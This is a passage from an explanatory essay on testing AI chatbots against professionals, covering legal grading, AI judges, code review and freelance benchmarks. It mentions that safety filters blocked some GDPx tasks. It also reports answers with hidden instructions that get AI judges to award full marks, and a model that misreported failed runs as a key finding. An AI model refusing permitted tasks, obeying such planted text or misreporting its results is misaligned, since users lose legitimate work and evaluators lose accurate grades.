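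The conclusion changes if the adviser makes serious mistakes too. If she misses two deadlines in every 100 cases, the chatbot causes only one extra loss of £5,000, and the two are about equally good. If she misses four, the chatbot is clearly better. A strict standard should therefore compare how often the chatbot and the expert make serious mistakes. Win rates do not measure this, and the professors' harm flags come closest to doing so.

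A chatbot's mistakes can also affect more people than those of a careless adviser, who harms only her own clients. A popular chatbot can give the same wrong deadline to everyone who asks about it.

Some testers apply a strict rule without comparing chatbots with people. In Artificial Analysis' version of Harvey's legal test, work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This rule, like all-or-nothing scoring in general, suits finished work better than first drafts that a partner will read.

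### How a chatbot can win and still be wrong

None of these results contradicts the failures that lawyers find when they check sources. Take a chatbot and a colleague who answer the same questions, with their errors falling independently. When one is right and the other wrong, a grader who notices the error picks the right answer. Otherwise she picks the better-written one, which is the chatbot's 75% of the time. If the chatbot is wrong in 10% of its answers and the colleague in 20%, the chatbot's win rate is

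0.90 × 0.20 + 0.75 × (0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20) = 0.735

| Chatbot's error rate | Colleague's error rate | Win rate if graders notice every error | Win rate if graders notice none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 73.5% | 75% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 75% |
| 20% | 10% | 63.5% | 75% |

In the bottom row, the chatbot is wrong twice as often as the colleague but wins most comparisons, even though the graders catch every mistake. In the top row, the win rate is almost the same whether the graders catch every mistake or none. A win rate near 75% is therefore weak evidence of how many errors the answers contain or whether the graders noticed them.

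Readers who don't know a field's jargon are likely to miss errors that come from misreading it, as one question in Vals AI's study shows. The question was whether California law lets a buyer cancel a deal, or claim triple damages, when "a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers recognised "sponsor" and "broker" as finance terms, realised that the question was about securities, and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80% because they took it for a question about real estate or cited the wrong part of the law. A clear answer about estate agents would have looked good to someone who didn't know the jargon, but the evaluators had a reference answer from a law firm that understood the question.

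A better test would combine the two methods. Experts would first choose blind between the human's answer and the chatbot's, then check the sources in both and record any serious errors, including those in the answer they preferred. The main obstacle is the time this would take. Even without this source checking, GDPval used nine comparisons for each of its 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. Each comparison took more than an hour, so the total is about a year's work for one expert, and a newer model may be released in that time.

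## Whether AI judges can replace expert graders

Most testers use an AI judge because few can get a year of an expert's time. *PRBench* compared 20 models on 1,100 tasks and ran every test three times, which required about 1.16 million yes-or-no decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. At fifteen seconds per decision, a lawyer or financial analyst would need more than 4,800 hours, and developers would have replaced most of the models by then. Salinas and colleagues used an AI judge for a similar reason, to compare newer models with their law professors.

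An AI judge may receive an expert's reference answer or a rubric along with the question and the answer to be graded. For the court cases in LegalScope, Han and colleagues gave the judge, GPT-5.5, the legal rule governing the issue, a list of things the answer must not do (such as adding facts), and three general scales from 0 to 4. The judge did no legal research of its own.

Testers check an AI judge's marks by having experts grade a sample of the same answers and measuring how closely the two sets of marks agree.

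### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose two graders mark 100 criteria. Both say yes to 50 and both say no to 30. They split on the other 20, with each of them saying yes to ten. They agree on 80% of the criteria, but some of that is luck. Each grader says yes 60 times, and two people who said yes at random 60% of the time would agree in

0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.52

or 52% of cases. Cohen's kappa divides the graders' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

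(0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

The same 80% agreement can give a much lower kappa. If both graders say yes to 75 criteria and no to 5, and split on 20 as before, chance agreement rises to 74.5% and kappa drops to 0.22. This matters more as models improve. If an answer meets 96% of its criteria, a judge that marked every criterion as met without reading the answer would agree with a perfect grader 96% of the time, but its kappa would be zero and it would miss every error.

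When graders give marks on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which typically counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. Weighted and ordinary kappas are therefore not directly comparable.

### How much experts agree with one another

If two experts often disagree about an answer, no judge can agree closely with both. For *PRBench*, pairs of experts graded answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks, and their average kappa was 0.589, almost the same as in the worked example. If their marks were also spread as in that example, they disagreed on one criterion in five, or three to four in a typical legal rubric, even though the criteria were meant to be applied the same way by most readers.

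The two lawyers who regraded part of LegalScope had weighted kappas of 0.676 for the relevance of the cited law, 0.560 for keeping to the assigned side and the given facts, and 0.559 for the validity of the argument. They graded 280 answers to only ten prompts.

Experts grading without a rubric can disagree much more. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts. The graders all had the model solution but no scheme for awarding points. The highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale where 4 is a pass. In another German study, a grading scheme narrowed the spread from 5.25 points to 2.94.

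Averaging several experts' grades removes much of this noise. When 17 American law professors graded the same essays in 1968, a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. A study's result therefore depends heavily on whether it compares its AI judge with one expert or with a panel.

### Judges that come close to experts

*PRBench* compared each AI judge with individual experts, just as it compared the experts with each other.

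| Grader | Average kappa with an expert |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| Another expert | 0.589 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |

The two OpenAI models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. On a second measure, the experts agreed with each other very slightly more than the models agreed with them. Scale AI chose o4-mini because it cost less to run. For 34 of *HealthBench*'s criteria, GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians was within the range of the physicians' agreement with each other, according to Nagl.

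Some comparisons make AI judges look better than they are. On a test called Legal Research Bench, AI judges agreed with the majority verdict of three attorneys at kappas of 0.71 to 0.73, while the attorneys agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.64. Nagl warns that these figures are not directly comparable, because a majority verdict contains fewer mistakes than one person's marks.

A simple model shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose half of the criteria are true of the answers, and each attorney marks 90% of all the criteria correctly, with independent errors. Two attorneys then have a kappa of 0.64, the same as in the study. The majority of three is right 97.2% of the time, so a fourth attorney of the same ability would have a kappa of about 0.76 with that majority. On these assumptions, the AI judges were slightly worse than an attorney, although the published numbers make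 them look better.

AI judges can also do well with a reference answer instead of a rubric. In LegalScope, human reviewers regraded 2,240 of the exam answers, and their marks correlated at 0.910 with the AI judge's.

### Real cases are harder to judge

The same judge did far worse on LegalScope's court cases, where its marks had a correlation of 0.312 with the average of the two lawyers' marks. The square of the correlation is the share of variation that the two sets of marks have in common, which was about 10% for the cases and 83% for the exams. The lawyers agreed with each other much more closely, so their differences explain only a small part of the judge's poor result. The estimate is rough because it comes from ten prompts. The lawyers had also used an earlier version of the instructions for one of the three grading scales.

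Han and colleagues had already revised the rubric twice. The first version was a checklist, and 80% of the marks were 3 or 4 out of 4 because fluent answers scored well even when they missed something essential. The second version was strict and treated ordinary omissions almost like a failure to answer, and the share of 3s and 4s fell to 40%. The final version gives partial credit for usable analysis and limits the marks for answers with serious faults, such as arguing for the wrong side. With this version, 70% of the marks were 3 or 4.

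One of the lawyers gave the 200 answers used to compare the versions an average score of 75.5. The final rubric produced a fairly close average of 71.3, but the lenient checklist that the researchers had rejected came closer, at 76.8. If a tester adjusts a rubric until the judge's average matches an expert's, the judge may still give high scores to answers that don't deserve them.

The judge was also inconsistent. It graded 200 answers five times each for keeping to the assigned side and the given facts. Only 45% of the answers got the same mark every time, and about a quarter got marks at least two points apart on the five-point scale. Invented facts, such as the emergency records that one model added to the malpractice case, should lower the mark for this criterion. Marks for argument, by contrast, almost never varied by more than one point.

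Random errors matter less in a comparison of models, because they partly cancel out over many answers. Averaging each model's marks raised the correlation between the judge and the lawyers to 0.703. The correlation between their rankings of the models was lower, at 0.459, probably because one very weak model, which everyone marked down, raises the first figure. A law firm choosing between two models could learn something from these averages, but a lawyer would learn little from the judge's mark on a single memo.

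### Three failed judgments

A much wider gap appeared in the Polish appeal-board exam, where the committee had admired the models' style. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, also had GPT-4o grade the three written judgments. They gave it the correct legal analysis and grading criteria taken from the committee's documents.

| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's mark out of 100 | GPT-4o's mark |
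|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50. The committee gave all three judgments zero out of 30 for legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each of them 28. Claude's judgment cited articles that do not exist. Bielik, a small Polish model, produced something closer to an outline than a judgment, with no proper header and a ruling on costs that did not fit its reasons, but GPT-4o scored it only five points below the best.

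Three judgments are a tiny sample, and GPT-4o is far weaker than today's models. The committee graded the work after the real candidates had finished, so it probably knew that machines had written it. Prejudice against machines might have lowered the scores by a few points, but it would not explain gaps of 51 to 77 points, especially since the committee could list the mistakes.

### Why the judge needs the expert's notes

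The Polish criteria were broad headings, such as whether the judgment used "existing, necessary and applicable laws". To apply that one, a grader has to look up each article, decide whether it fits the facts and work out what is missing, which is most of the legal work. An AI judge applying a criterion such as "States that the claim must reach the court by 3 March" mostly has to read the answer and find a date, because the expert did the legal work when she wrote the criterion.

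Nagl concludes that a task-specific rubric improves an AI judge's agreement with human graders more than anything else does. In a study of German law exams, GPT-5 agreed with the graders best when it had both their grading scheme and a sample solution. Its weighted kappas were 0.60 in criminal law and 0.91 in public law, compared with 0.31 and 0.58 when it had neither. On four American law-school finals, GPT-5's grades also followed the professors' more closely when it had their rubrics. But the grading scheme and sample solution that helped GPT-5 with the German exams made GPT-5.1 agree less with the graders.

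An AI judge told to act as an expert still does not grade like one. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) compared AI judges with specialists in dietetics and mental health. Agreement was generally lower in dietetics, including on the accuracy of answers. Telling the judge to act as an expert slightly improved agreement on some questions but reduced it on others, and in mental health, agreement on the clarity of answers fell sharply.

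Research that Nagl reviews suggests that without a reference answer, an AI judge agrees with experts only on questions it could have answered itself. With an expert's answer or criteria, it can often grade work that it could not have done. An AI judge therefore saves the expert from reading every answer, but somebody still has to prepare every task. For one Chinese legal benchmark, each task and its rubric took about three hours of expert time.

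An expert can list the deadline, the court and the statute in advance, but she can't anticipate every fact a model might invent. To notice an invented fact, an AI judge has to compare the whole answer with the whole file. That may be why LegalScope's judge gave such erratic scores for keeping to the facts.

### What can sway an AI judge

An AI judge may favour answers that resemble its own, a bias called self-preference. LegalScope's judge was GPT-5.5, and it ranked two settings of GPT-5.5 first and second on the court cases. In the lawyers' small sample, the higher setting came ninth. On identical answers, the judge gave GPT-5.4 Mini 91.7 against the lawyers' 76.7, and gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash 70.8 against their 82.5. The judge was not told which model had written an answer, but it may have favoured a familiar style. It also overrated some models from other companies, such as Qwen3 235B,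 so self-preference is at most part of the explanation.

Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) found less sign that judges favour their own company's models in *BenGER*, a test of German case solutions. Their main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, used a reference solution and ten general criteria, and its marks correlated at 0.76 with the average of three blind reviewers' marks. Five other judges, from several companies, ranked the 12 systems in nearly the same order. If GPT-5.4-mini had strongly favoured OpenAI's models, its ranking should have differed more from those of the Anthropic and Google judges.

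However, comparing judges cannot reveal a preference they all share, such as one for the way AI models write. On AI-written solutions, the main judge's correlation with the reviewers fell to 0.64. Nagl and colleagues also tested statistically whether this judge could replace a human reviewer. It passed against three of the five reviewers on solutions written by people, with or without AI help, but against none on AI-written solutions. The other five judges also did worse on AI-written solutions. The test is hard to pass with only 15 of these, but all the answers in a chatbot benchmark are AI-written.

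AI judges, like people, also tend to favour long answers. Law graders give higher marks to longer scripts, neater handwriting and more legal jargon. A judge that shares the graders' bias towards length will agree with them more closely, and the tester may mistake this agreement for good judgement. Testers can check for the bias directly by padding an answer with sentences that add nothing and seeing whether its mark goes up. Nagl recommends several checks of this kind, including giving the judge an empty answer, a copy of the facts, and an answer with a decisive reason removed.

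Some ways of influencing an AI judge would hardly work on a person. For example, an answer can contain a hidden instruction to award full marks, and the AI judge may follow it. In one set of experiments, such instructions succeeded in 56.9% of attempts on average against judges using rubrics.

### When experts disagree for good reasons

Two experts sometimes read the same rule differently and can both defend their reading, so disagreement between experts is not always noise. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) found a clear case in a mock Thai bar exam. Three trained examiners and 26 AI judges graded the same 15 essay answers, using the same official regulation and model answers.

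One question was whether a supplier could claim the price of some refrigerators from a company. The answer depended on an exception that protects people who deal with a company in good faith. Three candidates reached the right result without naming the exception. The grading regulation allows at most 1 point out of 10 for a correct result with unusable reasoning, and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but it has no rule for an answer that omits a key provision. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

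None of the 26 AI judges consistently took the strict view. Averaged over the three answers, the scores from 22 judges were in or near the lenient range, and those from three others were between the lenient and strict ranges. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, giving two of the answers 1 and 0.5, but it gave the third 5.5. Eight of the judges were also tested on the exam, with totals from 8 to 20 out of 30, and those with higher totals were no more likely to take the strict view.

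Most of the difference in consistency between the examiners and the AI judges comes from these three answers, because the examiners disagreed about a gap in the regulation and the AI judges mostly didn't. Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa but works for more than two graders, was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for three leading AI judges. Without the three answers, it was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the AI judges. A tester who saw only the first pair of numbers might conclude that the AI judges were much more reliable in general.

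The usual way of choosing a judge makes this worse. Testers pick the model that agrees best with a panel of expert examiners, so if two of the three examiners are lenient, they will reject a strict judge. Had two of the examiners been strict, the same procedure would have favoured strict judges, if any were available. Averaging the examiners' marks has a similar effect. The examiners gave one answer 1, 7 and 8, an average of 5.3, and the three leading AI judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. Those judges look very accurate against that average, although no examiner gave the answer a middling mark.

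The study covers one disputed point in three answers, so it cannot show how often AI judges overlook a minority view. In legal work, the minority may be the expert who has seen a court reject an argument because it relied on the wrong section. Nagl suggests that testers checking an AI judge should accept any defensible grade when there are several. He cites research in which raters had to pick a single label even when several were reasonable. Judges chosen for matching those labels performed up to 31% worse. The rubric's author can also settle the disputed point in advance by stating how much credit an answer loses if it omits the key provision.

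### What is left for the expert

Nagl considers expert-validated, rubric-based judges the best-supported design for comparing models, and useful for feedback on practice exams. For exams that count, he would use them only to assist the examiner, whom German law requires to read each script personally in any case. Letting AI grade only the easy items may save less time than expected. In one calculus exam, people had to grade about 70% of the items for the combined grading to be as accurate as human grading. An AI judge can still be a useful second reader. When researchers reviewed the largest grading differences between a professor and a model on American law exams, they found that the professor had made some of the mistakes.

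Validation also goes out of date. Updates to judge models have changed how harshly they grade by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. *PRBench* compared o4-mini's grading with experts' on answers by two models from 2025. Nobody knows whether o4-mini would agree as well with experts about GPT-6.2 Astra's answers, which it may be grading too harshly. Repeating the original check on 101 tasks with two new models would take each expert only about fifteen hours, at fifteen seconds for each of roughly 3,600 yes-or-no decisions.

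## How chatbots do on whole pieces of professional work

Answering questions is a small part of what most professionals deliver. Thomson Reuters, for example, tests its legal AI on a case in which a client has just received an antitrust complaint and wants a law firm to assess the claims and find possible defences. The complaint is the only document the software gets. The task is to pick out the relevant facts, research the law on each claim and defence, decide which defences might succeed, and write a memo for the client (Alexander, 2026, *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*).

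The model, unlike a bar exam candidate, has to find the relevant material, choose a method, detect its own mistakes and produce something the client can use. A mistake at one stage can spoil every later stage. If the model misreads when the alleged price-fixing ended, it may apply the time limit wrongly, discard the client's best defence and write a clear, well-cited memo recommending a settlement. Alexander (2026), in *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard*, warns that a result can look coherent even when an early step was wrong.

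Suppose a job has 20 steps, a model gets each one right 98% of the time, and any error ruins the result. The model then completes the whole job correctly in

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

or 67% of cases. If it notices and repairs half of its errors, this rises to 82% (0.99²⁰). On a single step, the same habit of checking would raise its success rate by only one point. Real jobs are messier, since some errors are harmless and others are easy to spot later, but the ability to catch one's own mistakes clearly matters more as the work gets longer.

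### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on the jobs of its own staff. Its article *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes the first attempt, in which researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over some of his regular tasks to AI agents, and the agents failed all of them.

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each had one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

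Staff graded the results by hand against a list of requirements, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI was content to hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues caution that the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so this score doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job. The models could suggest promising directions for research, for instance, but had trouble designing experiments to pursue them.

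In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It set their token budget, the limit on how much text each could produce, so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then mistakenly reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

An experienced researcher who saw so many missing answers would suspect a problem with the set-up before concluding anything about the models. But someone reading only the finished report would see a precise and fairly interesting number. Graders might have given the report full marks if their rubric required only a main finding supported by data.

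In a graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow, but it produced a graph so crowded with information that it communicated very little. A human designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. Hong and colleagues list learning a pattern from examples as one of the models' weaknesses.

Epoch AI dropped the task of making a basic chart from its test because Fable 5.1 can now make an acceptable one on the first try most of the time. Staff have partly automated this task in their daily work. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the average down, so the 65% score covers only the work that was still difficult in October and understates how much of the original list a model could take over.

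In November, Hong ran the tests again on six models, including the newly released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models met the standard for a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

Those 17 points are surprising because Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on it (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two did equally well on the tasks. The index would have been little help to an employer choosing between two leading models.

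The size of the gap is uncertain. In a set of 11 tasks, one complete failure lowers the average by about nine points, so if the November set was similarly small, two such failures could account for nearly all of the gap. The descriptions of the models' work are probably more useful to other employers than the averages. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a model could check its work several times and still leave the main fault uncorrected.

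### Code that passes the tests

Epoch AI's results do not show how many of the failures an automated check would have missed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured this in software by putting the same work through both automated checks and human review.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and the problem counts as solved if the change passes automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer also has to approve the change before anyone merges it into the official code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. METR mixed in 47 changes by human developers that the projects had originally accepted, and did not tell the maintainers where any of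 the changes came from.

The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes. Reviewers differ about style, and a project's standards may shift over the years, so METR treated 68% as the best score anyone could expect. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, METR recorded a score of 50%. Even after this correction, the models' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below their scores on the automated tests, compared with 35 points without it. METR estimates that maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests.

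The correction may overstate the models' performance, because it accounts for good changes that maintainers rejected by mistake but not for bad ones they accepted. On the other hand, some maintainers may have recognised the human changes from years earlier, which would have made the 68% ceiling too high. Neither problem seems large enough to eliminate the 24-point gap, which has a standard error of 2.7 points.

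Some of the rejected changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated parts of the program or, despite passing the tests, did not properly solve the problem. METR also asked how close each change was to being ready to merge. Most of the human changes were more than 80% of the way there. When METR counted every change above that threshold as a success, the models' scores were again about half their test scores, so minor objections explain little of the gap.

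Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests to confirm a particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. To check for this, METR had maintainers review 31 changes, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid solution for only one problem. On this benchmark, at least, the tests erred mostly by accepting work that an expert would send back.

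The comparison was hard on the models because they had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually reads the maintainer's comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions might also fix many of the problems. But the comparison was lenient in that the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally require, and the human changes averaged only about 17 lines. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap could be quite different for today's models.

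Checking that every citation in a legal memo exists is like running tests on code, except that it covers much less of the work. So I expect lawyers would reject an even larger share of the memos that pass this check than the maintainers did of the code that passed its tests, but nobody has run the same experiment in law.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, covers a much wider range of work. Its 240 projects come from fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Most are past work that the researchers bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed to carry it out, and what the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took more than 100 hours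 and cost over $10,000.

An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three people compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the work they had paid for. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority says yes. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could satisfy the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

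In October 2025, the best of six agents, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. A non-expert could have detected many of the failures. About 18% of the AI deliverables had corrupted or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. The most common fault was poor quality, at 46%.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree in

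0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94

or 94% of cases. The low automation rate is still credible, given how blatant many of the faults were, and the researchers audited every deliverable that evaluators had marked as a success. But the figure says little about how well evaluators will agree when half of the work is good enough to argue over. Mazeika and colleagues themselves expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. On average, they had spent 11.4 minutes on each decision.

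That problem has begun to affect automated grading. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that opened and inspected the files as a client would. The researchers adjusted its threshold until it matched human evaluators on four earlier models, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3%. On newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

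One of GPT-5.5's projects shows what such a judge can miss. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, which an architect would produce from a 3D model of the room. GPT-5.5 instead used an image generator to make a good-looking picture, and the 3D model it delivered alongside was misshapen and had no surface materials. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the geometry, and operating professional software is one of the things AI agents do worst.

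Models were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken professionals longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

### Attorney-reviewed work

The index leaves out projects that depend on talking to the client, and therefore much of what lawyers do. Thomson Reuters has built CoCoBench, a test closer to legal practice. More than 100 legal specialists contributed to its tasks. Each task has a request worded as a practitioner would word it, supporting documents, and a reference answer that attorneys drafted and reviewed. A former partner at a large law firm wrote the antitrust task. The test covers the finished work, the citations that the software collected along the way, and whether each source supports the claim attached to it.

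In August 2026, Thomson Reuters announced results for its own product, CoCounsel Legal, on 50 complex tasks that it estimated would take a lawyer an average of six hours each. CoCounsel completed each task in under eight minutes. Experienced attorneys rated the work for correctness, completeness, readability and fitness for professional use, and judged it stronger than an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks.

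If the attorneys judged well, this result is remarkable, because the model answers had been reviewed and should be better than what a busy lawyer produces alone. But on about 30 tasks, the product's work was no better than the model answer. Alexander does not say how many of those were near misses and how many would have misled the client. The eight minutes also exclude the time a lawyer would spend checking the work.

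Thomson Reuters sells CoCounsel Legal, and Alexander is the vice president responsible for its reliability. The announcement credits the result partly to the company's own legal content and says that products rank differently when testers use realistic work, but it gives no scores for other products. CoCounsel combines an AI model with Westlaw and Practical Law, so the 40% doesn't show how a general-purpose chatbot would handle the same complaint.

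GDPx, a test of general-purpose models from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is much less favourable to AI. Its 206 tasks come from eleven specialist fields, including law, finance and chip design, and by default it gives no partial credit in law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra led in late November with an average of 19.3% across all eleven fields, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Both models lost points in some fields because their safety filters blocked the task. Epoch AI ranked the two models in the opposite order, so one group of experts could reasonably recommend Astra and another Fable, each on the basis of realistic work.

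### How long a known weakness lasts

When GDPx appeared on 1 November, the best score was 12%. In less than four weeks, two new models raised it to 19.3%. The Remote Labor Index has a longer record, and because testers use the same projects each time, it gives a rough idea of how long the failures that experts find will last.

| Leading agent | Automation rate | Projects accepted, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
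| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | about 99 |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the developer is reporting on its own model. The number of projects is correct only if Anthropic used the full set.

Manus failed 234 projects. Fable 5.2 must have completed at least about 93 of these, or 40%, even if it also succeeded on all six of the others. About two in five of the failures that evaluators recorded in October 2025 had therefore disappeared from the leading model thirteen months later, but most remained. A lawyer who relies on a list of faults from last year will be wrong about many of them, but she can't assume that the new model has fixed them all.

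Part of this rise came from the test setup. For the 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and, where necessary, a powerful graphics processor. It also added a second agent as a critic, because the first tended to overrate its own work. The critic opened the files and compared them with the brief, and the first agent revised its work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5.

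A firm benefits from these improvements only if the product it pays for includes them. Someone who types the same brief into an ordinary chat window has no critic and may not have the leading model. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had rates of about 21%, half that of Fable 5.2. Many weaknesses that the best system no longer had in November were still present in other recent models.

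Weaknesses that are hard to define will probably last longer than those that are easy to define. An agent can check for a corrupted file or a missing page if someone tells it to, and developers can train a model to avoid such faults. It is much harder to define what makes a finding important or a chart too crowded. METR's results fit this pattern. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of changes that maintainers approved barely rose, but many changes that would once have failed the automated tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. The model had improved a good deal, and its remaining flaws were mostly ones that an expert would notice.

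An expert's finding is therefore incomplete without the date, the model and the settings. Ho originally suggested choosing real tasks and trying them again regularly, which takes less work once someone has written down what went wrong the first time. But an old list of faults is only a starting point, because a newer model's faults may be harder to spot. One client in the Remote Labor Index wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a new stone. Fable 5's ring was far better than those of earlier models, but a closer look showed that the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were still not of professional quality.

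## Who can run fair tests

Someone has to run these tests again whenever the models change, and the companies that can most easily pay for them also sell the products. In *There is no free benchmark*, Guha and colleagues ask who could test legal AI fairly. Lawyers have a professional duty to understand the technology they rely on, but there is little public information about how often most legal tools go wrong. Courts lack this information too. Many require lawyers to disclose any use of AI, and Guha and colleagues suspect that judges chose such a blunt rule because they couldn't tell safe tools from risky ones.

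Whoever runs a test chooses the task, the questions, the procedure, the measurements, the products to include and how much to publish. Any of these choices can make a product look better than it is, even if nobody says anything false.

### A narrow promise and an easy test

When Magesh and colleagues reported that Lexis+ AI gave false or falsely sourced answers to 17% of their questions, LexisNexis (2024) replied that it had never promised perfection, only that "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". A link to a real case could satisfy that promise even if the case didn't support the answer. In the Colombian test, real but unsupportive citations outnumbered nonexistent ones by 28 to one, so a company that checks only whether cited cases exist would miss most of the faulty citations.

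The choice of questions matters just as much, as Paxton AI's advertising shows. The company announced two scores of about 94%, from different tests. The earlier score was for a tool that checks whether cases are still good law, and it came from 2,400 easy questions about whether one case overruled another. Guha and colleagues link the company's "94%+" headline to these questions, but they produced only the earlier score. Paxton AI called them the "Stanford Casehold dataset", which is the name of a much harder test.

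Zheng, Guha and colleagues (*When Does Pretraining Help?*, 2021) built CaseHOLD, a set of more than 53,000 multiple-choice questions about what a case decided, because they thought existing legal tests, including the overruling test, were too easy. In the overruling test, a model reads one sentence and says whether it overrules an earlier decision. Judges usually announce this with words like "overrule" or "disapprove", and most of the other sentences don't resemble such announcements. For example, one describes a syringe in a purse.

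The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Overruling test | CaseHOLD |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| BERT, an early language model | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| BERT trained on court decisions | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Paxton's tool | 0.95 | not reported |

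Paxton's tool did slightly worse than BERT had in 2021, although BERT had the advantage of training on other sentences from the same set. Paxton reported 86% on its own collection of cases, which attorneys had reviewed and which is closer to the tool's real job.

### What counts as accurate

A tester can also bias the procedure, as Google did when it prompted Gemini in a nonstandard way and reported a lead over GPT-4. The choice of measurement can bias a test too, as with Paxton's other score.

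Paxton AI took 1,600 questions from a public file that Stanford researchers had released, 200 for each of eight tasks, such as naming the author of an opinion. Its tool answered 83.3% of them correctly, gave false information on 5.3% and declined to answer the remaining 11.4%. The advertised 93.82% leaves out the questions the tool declined. When asked about dissents that no judge had written, for example, the tool was right 62% of the time and wrong 7% of the time, so its accuracy by this measure was

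62 / (62 + 7) ≈ 90%

Declining is better than inventing an answer, and Paxton notes that it can be the correct response to questions about nonexistent dissents, so 83.3% is a little harsh. But when declining doesn't count against a tool, one that answered a single question correctly and declined the other 1,599 would score 100%.

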